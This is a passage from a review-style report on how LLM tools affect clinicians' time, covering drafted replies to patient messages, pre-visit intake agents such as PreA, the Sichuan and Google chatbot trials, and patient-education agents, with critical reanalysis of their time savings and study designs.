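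The San Diego pilot had a stronger design. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, recruited 52 primary care physicians and gave drafts to a random 25 of them immediately and to the other 27 three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who had not volunteered, served as a second comparison group without drafts. The analysis covered 10,679 replies. It compared physicians by whether they had access to drafts, whether or not they used them, so it included time spent on drafts they ignored.

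With drafts available, physicians took 21.8% longer to read messages (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time writing, but the interval ran from 16.6% less to 6.2% more, so it is unclear whether drafts sped up writing. Before the pilot, a volunteer typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds answering it. For such a message, the estimated changes are about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. The study was large enough to detect its target of a 20% cut in time, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

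The examples in the San Diego paper suggest why drafts saved so little time. One patient wrote that their knee had got better but their elbow hurt. The 103-word draft suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or physiotherapy. The physician kept the sentence about the knee, deleted almost everything else, and wrote that, without a recent injury, an X-ray was unlikely to show much and an examination should come first. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that the draft's advice was outside its scope, so a tool that was not supposed to diagnose had given advice about tests.

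In another case the LLM drafted an offer to prescribe the dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer by saying that the dose was rather high and asking what the patient thought. In both replies the physician had fewer friendly phrases to type but still had to work out the medical part.

### Later and larger studies

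In the Dutch study of 919 replies, sent by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties between March and June 2024, the draft supplied a meaningful part of the text in about a quarter (227). Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%), but in 302 of those, less than 10% of the wording matched the final reply. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident. Most studies count clicks on "Start with Draft" as use, so their figures probably overstate how much drafted text reaches patients.

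The 227 replies that kept more of the draft took a median of 153 seconds from opening the message to sending the answer, which was not significantly different from the 157 seconds for replies that started blank. Clinicians who kept the draft spent less time writing (74 versus 88 seconds) but more time before they started (53 versus 34 seconds), presumably because they were reading the draft. Those who opened the draft but discarded most of it were slowest, at 171 seconds.

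A more favourable reading is that patients got longer answers in the same time, since replies that used the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies started from blank. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed. Clinicians were probably also more likely to keep a draft when it fit, which should have made drafts look faster than they are. Practice might help, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues expect, since each participant sent only about nine replies on average in 16 weeks.

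Use of the drafts also varied between departments. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) followed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, health care staff started from an AI draft 19.4% of the time when the software showed one. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% faster than the 355 seconds from scratch. The researchers found that the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out this saving.

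*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports on a pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 outpatient specialties, from August 2023 to July 2024. Using a draft cut response time by an average of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3, a negligible amount according to the study. Clinicians saved less time even though they used drafts more often (43% of the time, against 33% for scheduling staff). This is probably because support staff answer many messages about appointments and clinic rules, for which the standard answer is usually right. A clinician still has to check the record before agreeing with a well-written draft about a symptom.

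### Drafts that nobody uses

The time that drafts save a clinician in a day depends partly on how long the clinician spends looking at drafts they don't use. Suppose a clinician answers 50 messages a day, uses the draft for 10 of them and saves 20 seconds on each after accounting for editing time, or 200 seconds in total. If they spend 5 seconds glancing at each of the 40 unused drafts, that also takes 200 seconds, so they save no time overall.

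The five seconds are a plausible assumption. In the San Diego group that got drafts first, median reading time per message rose from 26 to 31 seconds, although this includes messages where the physician used the draft.

If staff use a share u of drafts and save s seconds on each, the tool breaks even when a glance at an unused draft takes u × s / (1 − u) seconds. If glances take longer, staff lose time. The table applies the formula to the example and to the reported figures. Its last column gives the time saved on 50 messages if glances took no time, which is the most the tool could save at that rate of use.

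| Setting | Drafts used | Saved per used draft | Break-even glance | Most it could save on 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 20 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| NYU Tandon, all staff | 19.4% | 24 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| 13 specialties, clinicians | 43% | 3 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 1.1 minutes |
| 13 specialties, support staff | 33% (scheduling staff) | 23 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 6.3 minutes |

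Clinicians in the 13-specialty pilot would have lost the time they saved if they had spent more than about two seconds on each unused draft, which is barely enough to see what it is about. Support staff could have spent much longer. Even so, the most time that drafts could save is small compared with the 50 minutes a day that clinicians spend in the inbox, a figure that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite from earlier research.

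The NYU figure may also overstate the time saved. If the replies written from scratch include those where the clinician first read the draft and rejected it, their 355 seconds include time spent reading drafts, which makes the tool look faster by comparison. The San Diego study avoids this problem because its comparison group had no drafts to read.

A clinic can save more time by showing fewer drafts. In the worked example, if the software showed drafts for only 25 of the 50 messages and the clinician still used 10, the clinician would spend 75 seconds on the unused drafts and save about two minutes a day overall. The NYU researchers similarly recommend generating drafts only for messages that are likely to benefit. If the clinician used 20 of 50 drafts, the saving would be about four minutes a day, but hospitals have found that level of use hard to achieve.

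### Why use stays low

Use rose in some pilots, though not always because the drafts improved. One pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues covered primary care, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry, and staff used 17.5% of drafts overall. Rewriting the prompts reduced "thumbs down" ratings but did not increase use. The rate reached 35.8% only in a follow-up period, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. Staff sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

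*Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint, reports that 30 primary care physicians used 2,264 (11%) of the 21,073 drafts they saw between September 2023 and August 2024. Their use declined over the year, even though they reported saving time and mental effort. If the drafts had saved much time, the physicians would probably have used them more with practice.

Length and tone also affect whether staff use the drafts. At NYU, staff preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to a warmer tone, so a single prompt for a whole hospital will not suit everyone. In San Diego, some physicians disliked the "overly nice" tone, but one wrote that the empathy "makes me feel better sending it".

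At Ohio State, six primary care physicians volunteered to review drafts over several rounds while analysts improved the prompts. Two dropped out early, citing a lack of enthusiasm, and the other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool. They said that existing EHR tools could do much the same and that reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental load.

This contradicts the relief that Stanford's clinicians reported, though the set-up may explain some of the difference. The Ohio State physicians read drafts from GPT-3.5, an older model, in a spreadsheet without the patients' records. They judged one draft after another instead of answering their own patients. On the other hand, they had not already adopted the tool, so they had no reason to defend it.

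Lee and colleagues then had two physicians assess 201 of the later drafts against a standard framework for good medical communication. The physicians found only strengths in 53 drafts, only weaknesses in 55 and both in the rest. The drafts did well at opening politely and setting out next steps. They did worse at giving information (89 drafts had a weakness and 43 a strength) and at gathering it (60 and 43). The typical weakness in gathering information was an out-of-place or redundant question.

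### Estimating editing with edit-F1

Live pilots are slow, and by the time one ends the model is usually out of date. Researchers at Dartmouth College have tried to estimate the editing load without a live deployment. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, introduced edit-F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a draft matches the reply that a clinician wrote to the same message, known as the reference. The calculation has four steps:

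1. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a second LLM, the "judge", looks in the draft for content that the clinician would not have to rewrite. It either copies out that passage or reports that there is none. A sentence with a match counts as an expected match (EM), and a sentence without one counts as an expected addition (EA).
3. The software removes the matched passages from the draft and counts the sentences that remain. These are the expected deletions (ED).
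4. It computes precision, the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, as EM / (EM + ED), and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, as EM / (EM + EA). Edit-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a nurse would answer Maria in four sentences and the LLM drafts eight, two of which match the nurse's. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/4 and edit-F1 is 0.33. A four-sentence draft with the same two matches would score 0.50, so the measure penalises long drafts.

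The judge agreed with human annotators on whether a sentence had a match in 96% of test cases, although there were only 50. A looser version of the score checks only whether the draft covers the same themes as the clinician's reply, such as empathy, symptom questions or a plan for what to do if things get worse.

Seegmiller and colleagues tested commercial models on 100 partly synthetic messages, which they could share without exposing patients' data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with a prompt that explained the themes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25 with a plain prompt and 0.22 with the themes. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.05 and 0.09 with the same two prompts. Its precision with the plain prompt was 0.03, so almost nothing it wrote matched the clinicians' replies.

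The best models' scores are low, but they matched a given clinician's replies about as well as a colleague would. Three clinicians also answered 40 of the messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Much of what edit-F1 counts as editing is ordinary disagreement about what to write. For example, some clinicians like to tell patients what to do if symptoms get worse, while others think this burdens patients. A low score does not mean that a draft is wrong, and a model can hardly score much higher without learning the individual clinician's habits.

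### The missing questions

The theme scores show more specifically that three small models without any adaptation tended to explain and recommend where a clinician would ask for more information. This again moves the draft towards diagnosis and treatment. Across the test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while the models did so in 2% and 5%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, against 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82%, against 19%.

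Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require dietary changes. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Fixing such a draft takes only one sentence of typing, but the clinician has to notice what is missing, which is harder when the answer is fluent.

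Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on pairs of better and worse replies, which they built with separate LLM agents for each theme. With this method, called TADPOLE, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose from 2% to 29%, and the share with a medical assessment fell from 89% to 28%, close to the clinicians' figures. Models trained directly on 144,000 past exchanges still included symptom questions in only 2% of replies.

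The gain in edit-F1 was smaller. On average, TADPOLE raised the three models' scores from 0.16 to 0.20 on the partly synthetic messages and from 0.10 to 0.14 on real messages with carefully written reference replies. The researchers report a 33% overall improvement from adaptation, but this is relative to a low starting score. The best adapted small model scored 0.25, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital could run a model of that size on its own computers and keep patients' messages in-house.

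### What the Dartmouth study did not time

The study contains no evidence for the headline of Dartmouth's press release, that AI mistakes can take up doctors' time, or for its statement that physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them. No clinician edited a draft, nobody timed any editing, and the hospital did not use the models on live messages. The claimed 26% reduction in editing is also indirect, because it is the edit-F1 score of 0.26 read as a percentage. That reading assumes that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one, although deleting is usually quicker.

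In the same release, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that better-matched drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. He also guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Both figures are informed guesses. The release leaves measuring editing time to future work, and Patient Care Online (2026) noted that it reported no prospective measurement of clinicians' time. The studies that did time replies, at San Diego and the Dutch hospital, found roughly no change overall, which supports neither the headline nor Burdick's estimate of an hour or two.

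### Newer models and randomised evidence

The timed studies at Stanford, San Diego, the Dutch hospital and NYU, and the 13-specialty pilot, had all finished collecting data by the end of August 2024, and drafts have probably improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from two systems that the institution ran itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the drafts from these two systems to need less editing, rating the effort 1.46 and 1.41 on a four-point scale, against 2.38 for Epic's.

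This large difference suggests that the low use in the early pilots partly reflects weak drafts. But the clinicians only estimated the effort, and the researchers selected single messages without a longer exchange. Clinicians would also still have to read better drafts.

The San Diego trial still appears to be the only randomised comparison of drafted replies in a live inbox. Hu and colleagues classed it as the only randomised trial among the 23 studies in their review. It lasted six weeks and used a model from 2023. The most similar recent trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested discharge summaries and referral letters instead of messages. In early 2025, 17 ophthalmologists at Kyoto University Hospital wrote these for six simulated patients, either by editing LLM drafts or from scratch with templates. Editing a summary took 59 seconds less than writing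 one, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more, and referrals took longer with the drafts. Most replies to patients are much shorter than a discharge summary, so drafts can save less typing.

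## Taking the patient's history before the visit

Agents that take a patient's history before the visit could save clinicians more time than drafted replies to messages do. A drafted reply saves little more than typing, because the clinician still has to read the patient's message and work out the answer. Questions about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines take up a good part of a consultation, and the answers often settle the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An agent that takes a poor history can therefore do harm even if it doesn't suggest a diagnosis.

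### How the agent runs an interview

At each turn, the software sends the LLM its instructions, the conversation so far and, if the tool has access to the EHR, facts from the patient's record. The model then writes the next question. The instructions usually list the topics a history has to cover, such as the main complaint, when it began, past illnesses and medicines, and tell the model to follow up on answers that could change what the doctor does. For example, if Maria books a visit about a cough, a form would ask how long she has had it. An agent that can see her medication list can also ask whether the cough began after she started lisinopril, because a dry cough is a common side effect. It can also ask whether she has coughed up blood, which would make the visit more urgent.

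*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, an intake agent for Chinese hospitals built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked 209 patients, caregivers, community health workers, doctors and nurses to look for faults in early versions, then refined the agent in interviews with 300 simulated patients. On the advice of primary care doctors, they designed PreA to prioritise questions likely to reveal the most in a short time.

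The team also trained a version on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, and it did worse. In tests on another 300 simulated patients, it gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, suggested no tests in 39%, and left out questions that guidelines recommend. It had learned these omissions from hurried doctors, much as Dartmouth's small models still left out symptom questions after training on past messages.

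An agent also needs a rule for stopping, because the model can always produce another question and patients get tired. PreA's target is 8 to 10 turns, which came from the people who helped design it. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a depression-screening chatbot with a stricter rule. It can chat freely at first to build rapport but must start the screening questionnaire within 20 turns.

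Any such limit could cut off the important part of the conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* includes four test conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger only in later turns. An agent that ran out of turns before then would send the doctor a tidy but misleading history.

After the last question, the model sorts the answers into a fixed template. PreA's report lists the patient's details, main complaint, symptoms, medical history and family history. It goes beyond a history by adding suggested tests, treatment recommendations and one to three possible diagnoses, each with the evidence for and against it. A template should also show what information is missing, because "no chest pain" and "not asked about chest pain" mean different things to the doctor.

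Researchers have seldom checked how complete these histories are. Most evaluations measured diagnostic accuracy or user satisfaction instead, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports one exception, a small, non-randomised study that found more complete histories with a tool called Spine-GPT.

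### The PreA trial

Many Chinese patients go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a primary care doctor first, so the specialist starts with no referral letter. PreA is meant to supply one. From February to April 2025, Tao and colleagues recruited 2,138 patients and care partners in the waiting rooms of two large hospitals in western China, one in Guilin and one in Gansu. They randomly assigned each participant to use PreA alone on a phone, to use it with a medical assistant's help, or not to use it. The analysis covered 2,069 participants, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

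The specialist read PreA's report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers chose this awkward arrangement to stop doctors from copying the text into their notes. For patients in the third group, the report contained only their age and sex.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). The average was 3.17 minutes for patients who used PreA with an assistant's help. Consultations were shorter across age groups, income levels, education levels and medical disciplines, and at both hospitals.

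Patients and doctors also gave higher ratings, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Who rated | Without PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of communication | Patients | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness | Patients | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Interpersonal regard | Patients | 3.43 | 4.02 |
| Satisfaction | Patients | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Future acceptability | Patients | 2.81 | 3.79 |
| Report's help in coordinating care | Doctors | 1.73 | 3.69 |

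At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful or very useful for clinical decisions. Of those 72, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features and 56 named the history. The feature these doctors valued most often therefore doesn't fit the "non-diagnostic" label. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* similarly notes that the trial evaluated a broader intervention than collecting a patient's complaint. The trial doesn't show how much time a history alone would have saved.

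### What became of the saved minutes

The 1.27 minutes saved in the consulting room do not account for the time doctors spent reading the reports, which was 0.25 minutes with PreA and 0.07 minutes for the report with only age and sex. Including reading time, doctors spent 3.39 minutes per patient with PreA against 4.48 with the age-and-sex report, a net saving of 1.09 minutes, or about 24%. The consultation time already includes correcting PreA's mistakes with the patient. The figures exclude supervision of the tool and any later work it created.

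Patients spent about 3.5 minutes on the chat but had shorter consultations, so the chat and consultation together took about 2.2 minutes longer than the consultation alone had. Most would have been in the waiting room anyway, where waits averaged over half an hour.

Tao and colleagues also compared doctors in the trial with doctors outside it, in 80 pairs matched on specialty, shift, age group, sex and professional title. Those in the trial saw 15.3% more patients per shift (28.54 versus 24.76; confidence interval for the increase 3.4% to 27.2%).

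The time saved per shift depends on the share of a trial doctor's patients who used PreA, which was at most two thirds because one of the three trial groups didn't use it. At that share, the average time per patient would be 3.75 minutes. With the old number of patients, a shift's consulting and reading would have taken 93 minutes instead of 111, a saving of 18 minutes. With the larger number, it took about 107 minutes, so the extra patients used up 14 of the 18 minutes saved.

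The true share was probably lower, because 1,380 people used PreA during the trial, about 12 for each of the 111 specialists. Even if a specialist saw all 12 on the same day, they would make up about 44% of a shift of 28.5 patients.

| | Matched doctors outside the trial | Trial doctors, two thirds of patients using PreA | Trial doctors, 44% using PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per shift | 24.8 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
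| Consulting and reading per patient | 4.48 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 4.00 minutes |
| Consulting and reading per shift | 111 minutes | 107 minutes | 114 minutes |

At 44%, trial doctors spent slightly more time on patients than their colleagues. The break-even share is about 54%.

These calculations are only illustrative. The trial's doctors were not chosen at random and may already have been faster or busier than others. The table also assumes that doctors outside the trial took as long per patient as trial doctors did without PreA. Consulting time may not limit how many patients a doctor sees, since a shift presumably lasts much longer than two hours. Tao and colleagues point out that doctors can control their own workflow, so the effect of wider use could be larger or smaller.

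Still, if PreA did cause the increase, it added capacity, which benefits a crowded hospital, but saved the doctors little or no time. The increase is therefore weaker evidence that intake agents reduce clinicians' work, although 60 of the 111 specialists thought PreA reduced their workload.

The paper reports that patients of trial doctors waited no longer (33.5 minutes against 34.7) even though those doctors saw more people, but its comparison can't show that the extra patients left waiting times unchanged. For waiting times, the researchers used a different set of outside doctors, who saw about as many patients per shift as the trial doctors.

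### Objections to the trial

In an invited commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) calls the trial one of the more rigorous of its kind but disputes several of its conclusions. His main objection is that two of the three primary outcomes are ratings by people who knew or could guess whether the patient had used PreA. Patients knew, and doctors were not told but could easily distinguish a full report from one with only age and sex.

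Tao and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem for patients. They argue that it matters less because consultation times and ratings both favored PreA, the doctors' notes did not differ between groups, and consultations without PreA lasted about as long as usual at these hospitals. Basu finds these arguments reasonable, but novelty and extra attention could still have raised the ratings. He considers the shorter consultations the most reliable result. That seems right, although doctors who liked the tool could also have hurried.

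The control report, which gave only age and sex, explains much of the jump in the doctors' rating. Basu accepts that this is what specialists at these hospitals normally get, but almost any structured report would look helpful beside it. He also objects to the paper's description of the change from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the increase would be 268%. The difference of about two points is a better summary.

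Tao and colleagues infer that PreA can operate autonomously because the two PreA groups had similar results. They did not set in advance the margin that a non-inferiority test requires. This hardly matters for consultation time, because the published averages and spreads imply that the true difference between the groups was probably under 20 seconds either way. The larger problem is that the comparison tested the effect of help from assistants, who explained that the interface resembled WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and offered technical support. The result suggests that patients can use PreA without help, but it is no evidence that PreA's medical content is safe without a clinician.

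The trial had no safety endpoint, and the researchers did not compare diagnoses with a reference standard or track repeat visits, delayed diagnoses or injuries. Basu adds that shortening a visit that already lasted under five minutes does not clearly make it better. Patients reported that doctors were more attentive in the shorter visits, which counts against the worry that they were rushed, but most patients cannot judge whether a doctor missed something in those three minutes.

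Tao and colleagues did not test directly for harm, but they did check clinical notes for signs of automation bias. Using 876 notes from the three groups, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, to separate notes on PreA patients from the others. It did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. The researchers conclude that doctors did not simply adopt the model's suggestions.

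Basu replies that directly recording when doctors accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion gives stronger evidence than failing to detect a difference. The trial's design also limits the finding, because the report was on the patient's phone and copying it would have meant retyping it. Most hospitals would want to send the report straight into the EHR, which would remove that obstacle.

Experts also compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes. The two agreed on the history in 65.8% of cases, on the diagnosis in 66.7% and on tests in 70.7%, and disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7%. In the rest, about a quarter of cases, the doctor's notes were blank. Agreement does not prove that PreA was right, since the doctors had read its report before writing their notes. The same experts scored PreA's reports well above the notes (for example, 4.49 against 2.49 out of 5 for diagnosis), but the comparison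 included the blank notes.

PreA also involves commercial interests. According to Basu, WeChat's owner Tencent supplied computing resources and technical support, and the developers are discussing licences and plan to turn PreA into a regulated medical device. He advises hospitals to use tools like PreA under a clinician's supervision, to organise and speed up referrals.

### When the chatbot advises the patient

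A much larger trial in Sichuan found that a pre-visit chatbot can change treatment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomised access to a chatbot for 11,666 outpatient visits to 117 doctors in June and early July 2025. After booking, patients in the treatment group received a link to the chatbot, which asked about their symptoms, explained possible causes and gave general medical information. The doctors did not know about the experiment, so the chatbot could affect care only through the patients.

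Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Across all visits with access, the share that ended with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than in the control group (the average was 87%), and the share with a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher (the average was 23%). If access had no effect when patients did not use the chatbot, using it lowered the share of visits with a prescription by about 27 points and raised the share with a test by about 16 points.

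The chatbot's advice may explain this. In the conversation logs, 94.5% of its replies that mentioned a test recommended it without any caution, while 87.6% of those that mentioned antibiotics included a warning. The chatbot also usually raised these subjects itself. Tests came up in 58.2% of its replies but in only 8.5% of patients' messages. Chen and colleagues then gave the patients' opening messages to six well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines.

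The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test. That is plausible, and the models differed widely in how cautious they were about medicines. But a careful doctor who could not examine the patient might also suggest tests before drugs. Either way, patients brought the advice to their visits, and doctors who were open to patients' own research changed their decisions most.

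Chen and colleagues do not claim that care improved or got worse. Doctors in China overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be a benefit. Treated patients were also slightly less likely to come back within two weeks, and total spending did not change significantly. But some patients may have gone without a drug they needed, and some of the extra tests may have been useless.

Patients with access to the chatbot were less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice (84.5%, compared with about 90%), and slightly fewer were very satisfied. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so these figures are uncertain. Doctors whose patients had access were more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly (24.8%, compared with 19.4% of the other doctors), but with 171 respondents this difference could easily be due to chance.

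PreA's users, by contrast, were more satisfied. One likely reason is that PreA gave the specialist a report to work from, while the Sichuan chatbot gave patients expectations that the doctor might not meet in a nine-minute visit. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience* (Li, Zhang and colleagues), a survey of 394 Chinese outpatients, also found better ratings among users of pre-visit agents (4.15 against 3.76 out of 5). However, 28% of the users rated their health as very good, compared with 14% of the non-users, and the users tended to earn more. The researchers adjusted for both, but patients who choose such a tool probably differ in other ways too.

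The effect on workload in the Sichuan trial is unclear. The trial's registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists visit length as a primary outcome, but the paper's main text gives no estimate of it. Ordering more tests also adds to the results that someone has to read.

Another registered trial should show whether the history or the suggested diagnosis saves the time, which PreA left open. In *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, Chitla, Cui and Li (2026) planned to randomise about 150 visits in China to usual care, an agent that writes a summary of the patient's history for the EHR, or an agent that drafts the complete note, including a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The researchers will measure consultation time and compare the doctor's diagnosis with an expert's. They will also record whether doctors use, edit or discard the draft, which is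 the direct measurement that Basu asked for.

The trial was due to end in April 2026, and no results seem to be public yet. It has only about 50 visits per group. If consultation times vary as much as they did in the PreA trial, it could reliably detect only a saving of about 1.4 minutes or more, a larger saving than PreA's.

### Google's visit-preparation trial

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google agent that prepares patients for a visit and leaves the history to the doctor. They offered it to US adults in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. The agent asks what the visit is for, explains what is likely to happen, answers general health questions, suggests topics to raise and writes a summary. The control group used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal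 instructions, so the trial tested whether a structured conversation works better than an unstructured one.

Most participants dropped out before they could contribute anything:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People randomised | 5,960 |
| People who started a conversation | 1,656 |
| People in the analysis | 802 (866 conversations) |
| Conversations that covered all the patient's goals | 500 |
| Conversations with a survey straight afterwards | 460 |
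| Answers to the survey 14 days later | 95 |
| Answers from people who had seen a clinician by then | 59 |

Some of these losses weaken the comparison because the two groups may no longer have been alike. After randomisation, the researchers removed empty or unrelated conversations and ineligible people, which left 50% of the people who started with the structured agent and 42% of those who started with the control.

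Among those who answered the first survey, 73.8% of the structured agent's users felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Three primary care doctors, who did not know the study design, reviewed 272 completed conversations. They rated every step as comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the others.

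The doctors rated every step as clearly safe in 93.7% of the structured conversations, against 96.4% for the control. The difference was not significant, but the trial did not test whether the agent was no worse than the control. The doctors did not review the 42% of conversations that patients abandoned, and some patients may have left because the agent was doing badly.

Patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, which is direct evidence that satisfaction scores cannot replace checking the content.

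The trial provides almost no evidence about clinicians' work, because the researchers did not measure how long the visits took or ask the clinicians about them. Among the 46 people who had used the structured agent and then seen a clinician, 71.7% said they had raised the topics they prepared, about the same as the 69.2% of 13 people in the control group. Bringing a list of good questions may well improve a patient's visit, and quite possibly make it longer.

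Tan and colleagues state that the agent is not a clinical intake tool, which would need to ask more questions. The doctors judged its context gathering comprehensive in 74.6% of structured conversations, the lowest share for any step. Google has separately tried a more ambitious agent, AMIE, with patients in a clinic.

### Intake in mental health services

Mental health services could save more time with intake agents than other clinics, because their first interviews are long and almost entirely talking. But the trials above offer little evidence about these patients, because Tao and colleagues excluded people with psychological disorders and Google's trial excluded those with known mental health disorders. Published work on intake agents for mental health is still mostly prototypes and simulations.

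The simplest kind of tool gives a standard questionnaire in conversation. HopeBot uses the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3. It asks the questions in order, and patients answer in their own words. It scores each answer, asking again if the answer is ambiguous, and ends with a total, a severity level and a list of resources. A fixed questionnaire limits what the agent can get wrong, and staff can check the scores against the patient's answers, but it collects much less information than a psychiatric interview.

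*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compares clinicians with an LLM as interviewers of simulated psychiatric patients. The clinicians held 16 text interviews of about 20 minutes each, then filled in a form about what they had learned. The LLM did the same task. The clinicians marked about half of the form's items as unclear or not addressed, substantially more than the LLM did.

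The study's explanation is that the clinicians held back when the patient had not given clear information, while the LLM was more likely to commit to an answer. The LLM may also have learned more, since all of its messages contained a question, compared with 91% of the clinicians' messages. If an intake report states that a patient has no thoughts of suicide when nobody asked clearly, the psychiatrist may skip the question, whereas they would have to ask if the answer were marked "unclear".

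The simulated patients were not fully reliable either. One mentioned drinking wine although the patient's profile listed no alcohol, and another described past therapy in one session and denied it in two others. Real patients also give inconsistent answers, often because they are ashamed or don't yet trust the interviewer. A psychiatrist checking an agent's report for such inconsistencies might need to repeat much of the interview, which would use up most of the 20 minutes the agent was supposed to save.

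## Explaining conditions, results and treatment to patients

Unlike an intake agent, which asks the questions and passes the answers to a clinician, an education agent answers patients' questions, often before any clinician has seen the answer. Most of the time it could save is nurses' time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed 16 haematology nurses in Tianjin, China, who spent a median of 2.3 hours a day on health education. One of them used to repeat the same content at least three times a day. An agent that took over a quarter of this work would free about 35 minutes per nurse per day, several times the maximum that drafted replies could have saved in the pilots.

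### How developers build an education agent

The developer first decides whether the agent will answer from what the model learned in training, as a general chatbot does, or be instructed to rely on documents the hospital has approved. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, used the second approach for MedEduChat, an agent for prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic in the US. The standing instructions given to GPT-4o cover the agent's educational purpose, the functions it can call, how to run the conversation and which sources to use, mainly the hospital's teaching material and national cancer guidelines.

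Instructions like these guide a model but don't erase what it learned in training, so it can still make a claim that appears in none of the approved documents. MedEduChat's standard refusal includes the claim that the model was trained on "all of the established facts in medical science about prostate cancer". No developer could guarantee this, and the claim may lead patients to trust the model's other answers too much.

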